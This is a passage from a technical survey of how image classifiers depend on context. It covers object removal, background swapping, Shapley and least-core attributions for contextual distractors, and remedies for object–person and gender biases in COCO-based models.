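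They then applied grid saliency to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. When the network correctly labelled a rider, 22% of the context attribution lay on bicycles and 11% on buildings. When it mistook a rider for an ordinary person, bicycles received 10% and buildings 24%. For ordinary people, bicycles received 3% when the network labelled them correctly and 18% when it mistook them for riders. This is consistent with the network using bicycles to recognise riders. Position may explain part of the pattern, though, because the network sometimes mislabels only part of a body. In one example, it labelled the legs correctly but not the upper body, which was farther from the bicycle.

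A photograph of a cow on a road gives more direct evidence. The network labelled the cow a horse, and grid saliency attributed that label to the context. With the context removed, the network labelled the cow correctly.

### Removing objects from COCO photographs

The methods above explain one prediction at a time, but Shetty and colleagues used removal to test a classifier across a whole dataset. They cut one object at a time out of COCO photographs, following its hand-drawn outline, and used an inpainter to fill the hole. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because the inpainter filled larger gaps poorly. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on about 39,000 of the photographs. It gave each kind of object a separate score.

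Their consistency rule compares two kinds of edit. Take a photograph I that contains a keyboard, and write I − c for the same photograph without object c. For every other object j that they could remove, the rule requires

S(I − j) ≥ S(I − keyboard)

where S is the keyboard score. In words, a picture that still has its keyboard should never score lower for "keyboard" than the picture without one.

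The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases, where a photograph counts as a violation if removing even one context object pushes the score too low. The figure was 24% when based on the average over the context objects instead.

In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with only the monitors removed. The mouse classifier was the extreme case, violating the rule in more than 90% of cases despite an average precision of 0.88. Ordinary test photographs rarely exposed the problem because computer mice tend to appear near keyboards and monitors. Classifiers for visually distinctive classes, such as zebra, elephant and giraffe, were both accurate and consistent.

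The rule counts a violation only when the context outweighs the object, so the 34% leaves out many weaker forms of reliance on context. For example, the toy classifier passes because it gives the board alone a score of 4 and the person alone a score of 3, even though 3 is more than half of the full score.

Editing traces could inflate the figure. To check for this, Shetty and colleagues flipped the removed object's mask horizontally and inpainted that area instead, which leaves a similar trace but keeps the object. The output hardly changed. But they ran this check only on a segmentation network and presented the results as example images. They also found that removing most kinds of object had little effect on the segmentation of the others, which would be surprising if editing traces were causing the changes in output.

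The researchers then trained new classifiers with edited photographs included. Adding pictures with a random object removed and its label deleted reduced violations only slightly, from 34% to 32%. A second version added a penalty for each violation:

max(0, S(I − c) − minⱼ S(I − j))

where S is the score for object c. This brought the violations down to 25%, or from 24% to 14% by the average measure. For the mouse classifier they fell from 95% to 36%, and for the keyboard classifier from 58% to 28%.

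Mean average precision on the ordinary test set stayed at 0.60. The penalised classifier was trained to reduce violations, so unedited photographs are a fairer check than the violation count. On a collection of real objects in unusual situations, precision rose from 0.50 to 0.52 with the penalty and to 0.54 with random removal alone. Both gains were small compared with the large drop in violations.

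### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Removing objects one by one leaves the rest of the background in place. Xiao and colleagues replaced the background instead. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and made several versions of each picture:

- In Mixed-Same, the object appears on a background taken from another picture of the same class.
- In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, and in Mixed-Next it always comes from the next class on the list.
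- In Only-FG, the object appears on black.
- Three background-only versions hide the object with a black box, a black silhouette or strips of the surrounding background. The last is called Only-BG-T.

Xiao and colleagues used strips instead of an inpainter to avoid the flower-and-insect problem. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 after two kinds of training, and the last two rows are differences.

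| Version | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Only-BG-T | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Original minus Mixed-Rand | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Random guessing would get 11%. Xiao and colleagues use the last row to measure reliance on the background, because both mixed versions contain the same cut edges and pasting errors. Without this control, both networks would look equally dependent on context, since each loses about 20 points between the original pictures and random backgrounds. For the network trained on all of ImageNet, most of that loss already appears when the new background fits the class.

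Across the networks tested, the gap was 6–14 points for those trained on ImageNet and 13–22 points for those trained on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain the difference. Training with finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more data for the same classes had no noticeable effect. More accurate networks tended to get more information from backgrounds alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less.

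For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, since one such background per object is enough, and an average background misleads the network much less often. They also estimated that a classifier trained on the original pictures needed the background for about 35% of images, counting those it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly in the Mixed-Rand version. Some of these errors may have occurred because the new background was misleading or the pasting was poor, rather than because the classifier needed the old background.

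Training on Mixed-Rand pictures removed most of the dependence on the background. The network was 17.3 points more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds, and it performed close to chance when shown only backgrounds. It was also less accurate on the original pictures, where the background is a useful cue.

### Generative editing and current models

Newer inpainters produce cleaner backgrounds, which allows finer comparisons. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and checked each inpainted background by eye. They then pasted in objects from up to 918 classes, ranging from closely related to the original object to very different from it. They measured the distance between two classes by comparing the classes' weights in the last layer of ten trained networks and averaging the results.

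In all 35 models tested, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by about 9–19 points from the most similar to the most dissimilar pairs. The models included vision transformers and CLIP, so neither attention nor training on captions removes the effect. On the inpainted backgrounds alone, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time. That is lower than the 43.6% on ImageNet-9, but here the models chose among 1,000 classes instead of nine.

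The decline persisted when the researchers controlled statistically for the object's size, its position and visible edges around it. They could not fully separate the effect of meaning from that of visual fit, since an unrelated object may also clash with the scene's lighting or perspective. The shape of the curve depended on whether distance was based on word meanings or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts. Accuracy fell with distance on average, but on some backgrounds, more often those related to people, it rose.

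Bersch and colleagues examined the prediction from each image patch in one vision transformer. In some of the model's errors, many patches gave the right class but the final answer was wrong. The right class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose and tested it on the same images. But accuracy declined as object and background grew further apart mostly because more pictures had few patches that gave the right class.

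A stronger image editor is not always better for testing context. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs with an object of a random kind. They found that stronger inpainting models, such as Flux and Qwen Image, produced more realistic images but were less able to produce objects that don't belong in the scene, so they used the older Stable Diffusion. Their collection is a resource for training and testing, but they did not use it to measure how much classifiers rely on context.

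Researchers have begun to check the edits themselves. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) tests vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, by altering one element of a picture with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. The method outlines the region meant to change and uses an edit only if the picture changes enough inside that region and very little outside it.

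*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects to see how much a model's description of the scene changes. Its main editor, Nano Banana 2, can alter content outside the target area, possibly more when the object is large. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with MAT, an older inpainter that sometimes leaves visible marks but has different learned biases. The main finding, which held with both editors, was that the models' descriptions depended more on an object's size and central position, and less on whether it was a person, than people's descriptions did.

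## Dividing credit between object and context

Removing the person from the toy photograph lowers the skateboard score by 1, but adding the person to an empty image raises it by 3. The person's effect on the score depends on what else is in the picture. Cooperative game theory, which studies how people should share what they earn together, offers ways to combine all such measurements into one number per region.

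### The photograph as a game

The players are regions of the photograph. Each group S of players has a value v(S), which is the class score when only those regions are visible and a fill replaces the rest. In the toy photograph, the empty group has a value of 0, the board 4, the person 3 and both together 5. An explanation has to divide the 5 points between the board and the person.

Researchers can also use a different output as the value. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) gives the log-odds of the class probability, log[P / (1 − P)], as the typical choice. If the probability comes from a sigmoid, the log-odds equal the class score, so the toy game stays the same. With a softmax, the log-odds also depend on the other classes, and the person's credit can change sign, as in the earlier surfboard example.

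### The Shapley value

The best-known way to divide the total is the Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a thought experiment in which the players arrive in random order. Each player receives the average of what they add to the group that is already there. For player i in a game with n players,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

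where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i.

The toy photograph has only the two orders mentioned earlier. One gives the board 4 and the person 1, and the other gives the board 2 and the person 3. The board's average is 3 and the person's is 2, which add up to the full score of 5.

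The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions: the amounts add up to the total; interchangeable players receive the same amount; a player who never changes the value receives nothing; and if two games are added together, so are each player's amounts. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used this result to bring several existing explanation methods into one framework, called SHAP. Many later papers use that name for Shapley values of model inputs.

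Shapley values are unique only for a fixed set of players and a fixed value function v. Changing how removed regions are filled changes v, and splitting the skateboard into wheels and deck changes the players, so two Shapley maps of the same photograph can differ without either being wrong.

### What each method measures

The table compares five calculations for the toy photograph, first for the class score and then for the probability that the sigmoid computes from it.

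| Method | Score: board | Score: person | Probability: board | Probability: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the photograph | 2 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Removing one region from the photograph | 2 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Adding one region to an empty image | 4 | 3 | 0.482 | 0.453 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty image | 3 | 2 | 0.287 | 0.206 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 0.261 | 0.232 |

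The gradient describes very small changes to the photograph. The removal row shows what to expect if someone crops out the rider, and the adding row shows whether a rider alone could produce the label. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value instead divide the whole score. Adding the person changes the score by 3 or 1, depending on whether the board is visible, so the person's Shapley value of 2 is not the effect of any actual edit.

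Shapley makes a similar distinction in an economic example where a landlord and peasants produce a crop together. Under pure competition, each peasant earns what one more labourer would add at full production, which resembles the removal row. The Shapley value also counts what the peasant would add to smaller workforces.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on the score because both split the overlap evenly. On the probability, the person's share is 42% with integrated gradients and 47% with the Shapley value. With the Shapley value, the cue added first gets almost all the credit because either cue alone nearly saturates the sigmoid, and each cue is added first half the time. Integrated gradients increases both cues together, and most of the rise in probability happens early, while the board's slope is still about a third larger than the person's.

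The two methods are nevertheless closely related. For games with infinitely many players, each negligible, Shapley gives a formula for the value that integrates partial derivatives along a straight line from no players to the full group. Integrated gradients from an empty image has the same form. One can therefore think of it as a Shapley value for a photograph in which each cue has been cut into infinitely many tiny pieces.

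### The interaction between two cues

The overlap in the toy score can be measured directly. The interaction between the board and the person is

v(both) − v(board) − v(person) + v(neither) = 5 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −2

A negative interaction means the cues are redundant, so together they add less than the sum of what each adds alone. A positive interaction means they reinforce each other.

Shapley values don't distinguish these cases. For all three classifiers in the next table, the board has a Shapley value of 3 and the person has a value of 2.

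| Skateboard score | Board alone | Person alone | Both | Interaction | Drop without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4b + 3p − 2bp | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 1 |
| 3b + 2p | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2b + p + 2bp | 2 | 1 | 5 | +2 | 3 |

The first classifier is the most likely to report a skateboard when the image shows only a person, and the last is the most likely to miss a skateboard without a rider. A map with one number per region cannot contain all this information, because it has only two numbers for the ordinary photograph and the classifier's behaviour depends on three. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule that the Shapley value divides each interaction evenly among the features involved.

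A grid can show the interactions between features that a map leaves out. *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) describes one with a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each pair. For the toy classifier, the board and the person each receive half of the −2 interaction. Subtracting that half from their Shapley values gives main effects of 3 + 1 = 4 and 2 + 1 = 3, the original terms of the score. But a photograph divided into 49 patches has 1,176 pairs, far too many to inspect one by one.

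With more than two regions, the interaction between a pair can also depend on which other regions are visible, and averaging over these cases can hide it completely. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) shows this with a function that outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are present. A similar example is a classifier that scores 1 if any two of wheels, deck and person are visible. The interaction between the wheels and the person is +1 while the deck is hidden and −1 once it is visible, so their Shapley interaction index, which averages the two, is 0. Several other indices exist, and they can disagree. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the standard Shapley interaction index no longer adds up to the total once it includes pairs.

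Even a correct interaction of −2 can have more than one meaning. Two cues might each score 2 alone and still score 2 together, because either can substitute for the other. Or a rider might score 2 alone, snow 0, and the two together 0, because the snow switches off the rider's effect. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) separates such cases by comparing a feature's effect alone, its effect in context and the effect of everything else. In synthetic tests with known answers, interaction values alone never separated the two mechanisms, while this method identified them about 75% of the time. In eight real datasets, the two features acted in different ways in 45–57% of the compared pairs with nearly equal SHAP values. Oh tested models of tabular data, so the percentages may not carry over to image classifiers, but the ambiguity is mathematical and applies to any model.

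### A person who lowers the score

In the toy photograph, the person always raises the score, but by less when the board is visible. In a real photograph, a region might raise the class score when little else is visible but lower it when the rest of the image is visible. Suppose a second classifier is given an image with three regions: the wheels, the deck and the person.

| Visible regions | Skateboard score |
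|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Wheels, deck or person alone | 2 |
| Wheels and person, or deck and person | 4 |
| Wheels and deck | 6 |
| All three | 5 |

Removing the person from the full photograph raises the score from 5 to 6. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call such a region a contextual distractor. A region qualifies whenever adding it to the rest of the image lowers the score of the class being explained, even if the prediction stays correct or the region supports a different class. In Oh's scheme, the person's effect is "reversed" because it is +2 alone and −1 in context.

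To find the person's Shapley value, consider each possible position in the order of arrival:

- If the person comes first, the score rises from 0 to 2.
- If the person comes second, after either the wheels or the deck, it rises from 2 to 4.
- If the person comes last, it falls from 6 to 5.

Each position is equally likely, so the person's value is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = +1. The wheels and the deck receive 2 each. On the map, the person would appear as mild evidence for "skateboard", although removing the person from the full picture raises the score.

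Writing the score as a sum shows why. Each region contributes 2, the wheels and deck together add another 2, and when all three regions are present, the score drops by 3. The Shapley value divides that −3 equally among the three regions, so the wheels and deck are assigned two thirds of a penalty that appears when the person is added to them.

### The least core

The least core is a different way to divide the total. It looks at every group of players and compares what its members receive with what the group would be worth by itself. If the group receives less, the difference is its shortfall. The least core contains the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible:

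minimise ε, subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every group S, with x(all) = v(all)

where x(S) is the total that the members of S receive.

In the three-region game, two of these conditions determine the person's amount. The person alone is worth 2 and must receive at least 2 − ε. The wheels and deck together are worth 6 and must receive at least 6 − ε, which leaves at most 5 − (6 − ε) = ε − 1 for the person. Both conditions can hold only if 2 − ε ≤ ε − 1, so ε must be at least 1.5. At that value, the person receives 0.5 and the wheels and deck share 4.5. If the wheels and deck get 2.25 each, every other group is also within 1.5 of its worth, so 1.5 is the minimum. Under the Shapley value, the wheels and deck together receive only 4, which is 2 less than their worth.

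The least core gives the person half as much as the Shapley value does, but the amount is still positive because the least core counts the 2 that the person would be worth alone as well as the harm in the full picture. In the original toy photograph, both methods give the board 3 and the person 2, which is the only division that achieves the smallest possible shortfall of 1.

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, proposed the least core for explaining machine-learning models. Much of their argument is economic. Companies that supply training data have a reason to leave if they receive less than their data would earn elsewhere. This argument has little force for attribution maps because regions of a photograph can't leave. A more relevant reason is that the least core makes it harder for a region to gain credit at the expense of a group of regions that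 scores highly without it.

Yan and Procaccia use the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares, which meets the first three conditions for the Shapley value but not the condition about adding games. They consider that condition dispensable, but without it, the difference between a "skateboard" map and a "surfboard" map need not equal a map of the difference between the two scores.

### How large the gap must be

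Nagarajan and colleagues proved a lower bound on the difference between the two methods. Treat the distractor as one player and let m be the number of other regions. Write rⱼ for the average change in score when the distractor joins j of them, so rₘ is its effect on the complete picture. If φ is the distractor's Shapley value, x its amount under any least-core division and ε* the smallest possible shortfall, then

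φ − x ≥ [1 / (m + 1)] × Σ (rⱼ − rₘ) − ε*, for j = 0 to m − 1

The Shapley value exceeds the least-core amount by at least the distractor's average effect minus both its effect on the complete image and the shortfall.

The proof starts from the requirement that all the other regions together receive at least their own worth minus ε*. The distractor can therefore receive at most rₘ + ε*. The Shapley value is the plain average of r₀ to rₘ, and subtracting the limit from that average gives the formula. In the three-region game, the person's average effects are 2, 2 and −1, so the bound is (3 + 3) / 3 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is exactly the difference between 1 and 0.5.

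The theorem assumes that the average effect never rises as more regions become visible, so no term in the sum is negative. If the shortfall is large, the bound can still fall below zero and guarantee nothing.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved the result for averages that weight the context sizes differently. Moving weight towards larger contexts shrinks the gap and can reverse its sign. If only the complete picture counted, the person in the three-region game would receive −1, less than the least core's 0.5. The Shapley value does not reflect the harm because it gives the complete picture no more weight than the empty one. A different average could correct this without the least core.

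### The red marker

To test the theory on images, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They added a red marker to every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and none of the bird pictures. They then divided each cat picture into 64 patches and measured how the marker changed the cat score with different patches visible.

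For each network, they kept 100 correctly classified cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. Weak contexts were the 20% with the lowest cat scores before the marker was added, and strong contexts were the 20% with the highest. On average, the marker changed ResNet-50's cat score by +0.35 in weak contexts and −0.37 in strong ones. For the transformer, the changes were +0.92 and −1.33. Perhaps the marker helps in weak contexts because it rules out birds, and hurts in strong ones because it suggests a dog.

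The average Shapley value of a marker patch was 0.220 for ResNet-50 and 0.419 for the transformer. The average least core value was 0.041 for ResNet-50 and −0.221 for the transformer, so by this measure the marker was harmful on average only for the transformer. These averages cover the pictures with patches that the marker covered sufficiently, 74 for ResNet-50 and 80 for the transformer.

When the researchers treated the whole marker as one player and gave larger contexts more weight in the average, the gap for ResNet-50 fell, as predicted, from 0.457 to −0.145.

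### Flags and flames

The second experiment used Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people judged whether the image features a classifier uses belong to the object. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for distractors among the features that most annotators had judged to be outside the object. They divided each image into 49 patches and kept a region only if its average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. The effect also had to have the expected sign in at least 60% of the sampled contexts of each kind. They found 354 distractors for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16.

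For comparison, they chose 200 random regions per network that affected the score but did not show this reversal. The table gives the average total attribution for each type of region.

| Network | Regions | Shapley value | Least core | Shapley value higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 354 distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 random regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
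| ViT-B/16 | 200 random regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In a picture of a flagpole, the distractor was a US flag. Adding the flag to one sampled context that already had a strong flagpole score lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05, but the flag still received 3.76 under the Shapley value and 1.77 under the least core. For a stove with a visible flame, adding the flame to one strong context lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80, but the flame received 3.60 under the Shapley value and 0.85 under the least core.

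The random regions make it unlikely that the Shapley value simply gives more credit to any region that matters. But the least core also gave the distractors clearly positive credit on average. Someone looking at only one of the maps would probably conclude that the flag supported "flagpole", and only comparing the two would suggest otherwise.

The results don't show how common such regions are, because the researchers selected the distractors for sign reversal. The selection may also exaggerate the reversal. The score of a partly hidden picture depends on which patches are visible, so a context can have a high score because of a lucky combination. Almost any further change, even adding a harmless region, would then tend to lower the score. Sorting contexts by score before adding the region therefore favours the pattern the researchers were looking for.

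### Cost and sampling

Computing the least core exactly requires the value of every group of regions, and 49 patches form about 563 trillion groups. Exact Shapley values require the same information, so in practice both methods use a sample of groups.

Yan and Procaccia proved that a manageable sample of groups is enough to find a division in which most groups fall short by no more than the true least-core amount. However, a distractor's low credit may depend on a single group, which the sample can miss. Suppose a sample of the three-region game includes every group except the one containing only the wheels and deck. The smallest possible shortfall is then 0.5, and the only division that achieves it gives the wheels and deck 1.5 each and the person 2, so the region that lowers the score now has the highest attribution.

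In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026) found the same weakness in 60 synthetic games with 10 or 14 players. They ranked the players by credit and measured how reliably the harmful ones came last, with 1 as a perfect score. The least core with the smallest sum of squares scored 1.00 when it used every group and 0.88 when it used a 10% sample. For identifying useful players, the score fell only from 1.00 to 0.98. Shapley values' score for identifying harmful players also fell, from 0.79 to 0.55.

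The image experiments used far sparser samples. In the marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 of about 18 quintillion possible groups of patches, including each patch with a probability of one half. They added the empty and complete pictures, but not the picture with everything except the marker, which the theorem depends on. The measured gaps agree with the theorem's prediction, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

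The least core can also contain many divisions. In one six-player game from Kera and colleagues, two identical distractors had to share a total of −20. A standard solver gave one of them +5 and the other −25. The nucleolus, a rule that also minimises the second-largest shortfall, then the third and so on, gave each −10. Computing the nucleolus for 16 players took an average of 36 minutes in the runs that finished, and half the runs exceeded the one-hour limit. Kera and colleagues developed a smooth approximation that took about five seconds, but it still requires evaluating every group, so it would be impractical for 49 patches.

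Testing a region already suspected of being a contextual distractor takes much less computation. Running the network once with the region and once without it shows the region's effect on the complete image, although the result still depends on the values used to fill the removed region.

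## Predictions driven by people in the scene

In everyday photographs, the region suspected of changing a prediction is often a person. The person can lead a model to report an object, as when a rider raises the score for "skateboard", and removing the person tests for this effect. The surroundings or the person's appearance can also determine what the model reports about the person, such as a gender or a profession. Hiding the person shows what the model predicts from the surroundings alone, but testing the effects of appearance requires edits that change one feature of the person at a time.

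### Choosing the biased pairs

Singh and colleagues studied the first direction using the ratio described earlier, which compares a network's average probability for an object with and without its companion. They trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the COCO training photographs and computed the ratios on the other 20%. For each object, they considered only companions that appear in at least a fifth of its photographs and kept the one with the highest ratio.

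The 20 objects with the highest ratios became the test cases. The companion was a person for nine of them: wine glass, handbag, skis, sports ball, remote control, snowboard, tennis racket, skateboard and baseball glove. The other pairs included microwave and oven, and car and road.

The ratios are unstable. For baseball gloves, the ratio was 339 in the original study but 31 in the reproduction by Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021). The choice of objects was more stable, with 18 of the 20 appearing on both lists.

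### Pushing two maps apart

In a photograph of a skateboarder, the ordinary network's class activation map for "skateboard" was bright on the person. The network did not recognise a skateboard photographed without a person. This second observation is stronger evidence that the network relied on people to recognise skateboards, because the leakage between cells described earlier makes the map a less reliable guide to which part of the image mattered.

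The first remedy that Singh and colleagues tried was to penalise overlap between the two maps. For each training picture that contains both categories, the penalty is

L = Σᵢ M_skateboard(i) × M_person(i)

where i runs over the cells of the grid. Suppose the skateboard map has a value of 2 on the rider and 4 on the board, and the person map has 5 and 1. The overlap is 2 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 14. If training removes the rider from the skateboard map, it falls to 4. But it would fall to 0 if the skateboard map moved to a patch of empty sky. A second penalty therefore keeps both maps close to those of an ordinary network.

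The two penalties conflict because the ordinary skateboard map already includes the rider. With the original settings, Kim and colleagues got maps that shrank to small spots far from the objects. Weighting the second penalty ten times as heavily worked best, and much larger weights made the method less effective.

After this training, the network's skateboard map highlighted the board whether or not a person was in the picture. This is only weak evidence that the network relies on different features, because the training directly rewarded such maps. Accuracy on images of skateboards without people is a better test.

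### Reserving features for the object alone

The second method leaves the maps alone and divides the network's 2,048 pooled features into two halves:

S = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

When a training picture shows a skateboard without a person, the method replaces x₂ with its recent average and does not update w₂, so these pictures train only the first half. All other pictures train both halves, and the finished network uses all its features on every picture.

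Because boards without riders are rare, the method also gives them extra weight, equal to the square root of the ratio between the two counts, which for skateboards is √(2,473/38), or about 8. Kim and colleagues found that the split and the weighting were both necessary. Average precision on objects without their companions was 23.9% for the ordinary network, 23.6% with the split alone, 24.0% with the weighting alone and 28.1% with both.

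Unlike the overlap penalty, feature splitting lets the network keep using the rider when one is present. Maps drawn separately from the two halves of the features suggest that the split worked as intended. The first half highlighted objects such as handbags and cars, and the second highlighted people and roads. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern.

### Results with and without the usual companion

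The table gives average precision in percent, from the original study and the reproduction.

| Objects and training | Without companion, original | Without companion, reproduction | With companion, original | With companion, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboard, ordinary | 14.8 | 21.1 | 91.3 | 91.7 |
| Skateboard, overlap penalty | 22.6 | 30.5 | 91.1 | 91.7 |
| Skateboard, feature splitting | 34.4 | 42.0 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
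| All 20 objects, ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| All 20 objects, overlap penalty | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| All 20 objects, feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |

The reproduction supports the main result, although the gains were uneven. Feature splitting raised precision on baseball gloves without people from 2.2% to 31.7%, but it made no difference for handbags and slightly lowered precision for remote controls. Deleting the training pictures in which any of the 20 objects appeared with its companion did a little better on objects without companions, at 29.0%, but lowered precision on objects with companions from 65.0% to 59.6%.

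Much of the difference between 21% and 92% for skateboards could come from the measure rather than from the classifier's dependence on riders. Average precision falls when the pictures to be found are rare, and the test set has 1,068 skateboards with a person and 24 without. If a classifier treated both kinds identically and ranked 50 pictures without skateboards above all of those with one, its average precision would be about 85% for skateboards with a person and 19% for those without. Comparisons between training methods on the same pictures don't have this problem.

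Small numbers also affect how much the improvement matters in practice. Kim and colleagues counted an object as recognised if its probability reached 0.5. By that standard, feature splitting recognised only one skateboard without a person that the ordinary network missed, and both missed 11 others. The method mostly moved such skateboards up the ranking.

In the reproduction, Kim and colleagues also compared maps from the ordinary network and the one with the overlap penalty, using pictures that only the second network got right. The maps looked very similar, so someone choosing between the networks by their maps could easily have missed the improvement.

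### Tennis rackets with the people hidden

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, measured a classifier's reliance on people by editing photographs. They fine-tuned a smaller network, ResNet-18, on COCO. In pictures with both a tennis racket and a person, they covered the person in grey and left the racket in place. The network's prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time.

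Grey patches can disrupt a network for other reasons, as the freight-car example showed, but the results on unedited photographs were similar. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without. Those two groups may also differ in viewpoint, which stays the same when a picture is edited. Each test covers a weakness of the other, so together they are good evidence that the network relied on people.

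The reverse error, detecting a racket that wasn't there, was much rarer. It occurred only in pictures with people and lowered the network's accuracy on those pictures by just 0.5 percentage points. But most pictures of people have nothing to do with tennis, so this average is weak evidence of how often the network makes the error when a player is on a court with the racket out of view.

In one of their examples, the gradient map for a tennis picture misleadingly suggested that the network was not relying on the person. The network failed to detect the racket once they removed the person, but still detected a racket once they removed the racket itself.

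Repeating the test for about 2,700 pairs of objects revealed 29 in which hiding the second object changed the prediction for the first at least 40% of the time. One of these pairs was toothbrush and person. People appear in 54% of toothbrush pictures, the same share as in all COCO pictures, so a co-occurrence count would have missed this pair. Perhaps a toothbrush is hard to recognise without the hand and mouth next to it.

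Even when two objects often appear together in training, a network may not rely on one to identify the other. In a separate experiment, Plumb and colleagues varied how often 13 pairs of objects appeared together in training. For five pairs, the networks lost little or no accuracy on a balanced mix of pictures, even when the two objects had almost always appeared together in training.

Their remedy adds edited pictures to the training set until the person no longer helps predict the racket. If 90 training pictures show both, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither, the method brings each group to 90. Removing one object at random, as Shetty and colleagues did, would instead give groups of 90, 55, 55 and 110. Rackets would then appear in 62% of the pictures with people and 33% of those without, so the person would remain a useful cue.

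COCO is less balanced than this example, so the researchers used a version that adds equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the main object. This keeps the grey patches from becoming a new cue. Average precision on a balanced mix of pictures rose modestly, from 46.2% to 47.3%, while precision on the ordinary test set fell from 64.1% to 63.7%.

They also tested both remedies on UnRel, a collection of images of objects in unusual situations. Precision rose from 38.9% to 41.3% with edited pictures but only to 39.6% with feature splitting. Singh and colleagues reported a larger rise for feature splitting on UnRel, from 42.0% to 52.1%, and Kim and colleagues reported one from 43.0% to 49.9%. The studies used different networks and tested different objects, so the benefit of feature splitting seems to depend on the set-up.

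All of these networks are several years old, but the 2026 comparison by Gairola and colleagues suggests that the problem persists. In that comparison, current models did worse on unusual pairings, such as a skateboard with a cat. It used different tests, so its figures don't show whether the problem has become smaller.

### Gender words in captions

*Women Also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) studied the second direction in image captioning rather than classification. A captioning model produces a sentence one word at a time, and each word depends on the picture and the words before it. A map therefore explains the probability of one word at one point in the sentence. Language patterns in the training captions can also favour "man" or "woman", and a map of the picture cannot show their effect.

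The study used COCO photographs whose human-written captions mentioned either a man or a woman, but not both. The labels therefore record how annotators described someone's appearance, not how that person identifies. Men outnumbered women by about three to one. An ordinary captioning model used the wrong gender word for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men.

The model's captions also exaggerated the link between gender and objects. Among captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person, 81% of the model's referred to a man, compared with 40% of those written by people.

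To test whether the gender words depended on the person, the researchers made two maps for each word, one with Grad-CAM and one with occlusion, which blanks out one square of a 10 × 10 grid at a time. They then checked whether each map's highest point fell inside the person's outline. The test used 1,000 photographs, half of men and half of women, and supplied the human captions so that all models explained the same words.

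| Source of the map | Peak on the person, Grad-CAM | Peak on the person, blanking squares |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary model | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Equalizer | 47.5% | 53.7% |

For the ordinary model, more than half the peaks fell outside the person. These peaks fell on umbrellas, benches and suitcases more often for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas more often for men. Some of them may lie just outside the person's outline, because the squares are coarse. The test also considers only the peak, so it cannot measure how much of the evidence came from context.

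Equalizer is the model that Hendricks and colleagues trained to depend less on the surroundings. Its training adds two penalties to the usual one:

- For a copy of the picture with the person covered in an average colour, the penalty is |P(woman) − P(man)|, which is lowest when the two words are equally likely.
- For the original picture of a woman, it is P(man) / P(woman), and for a man it is the reverse.

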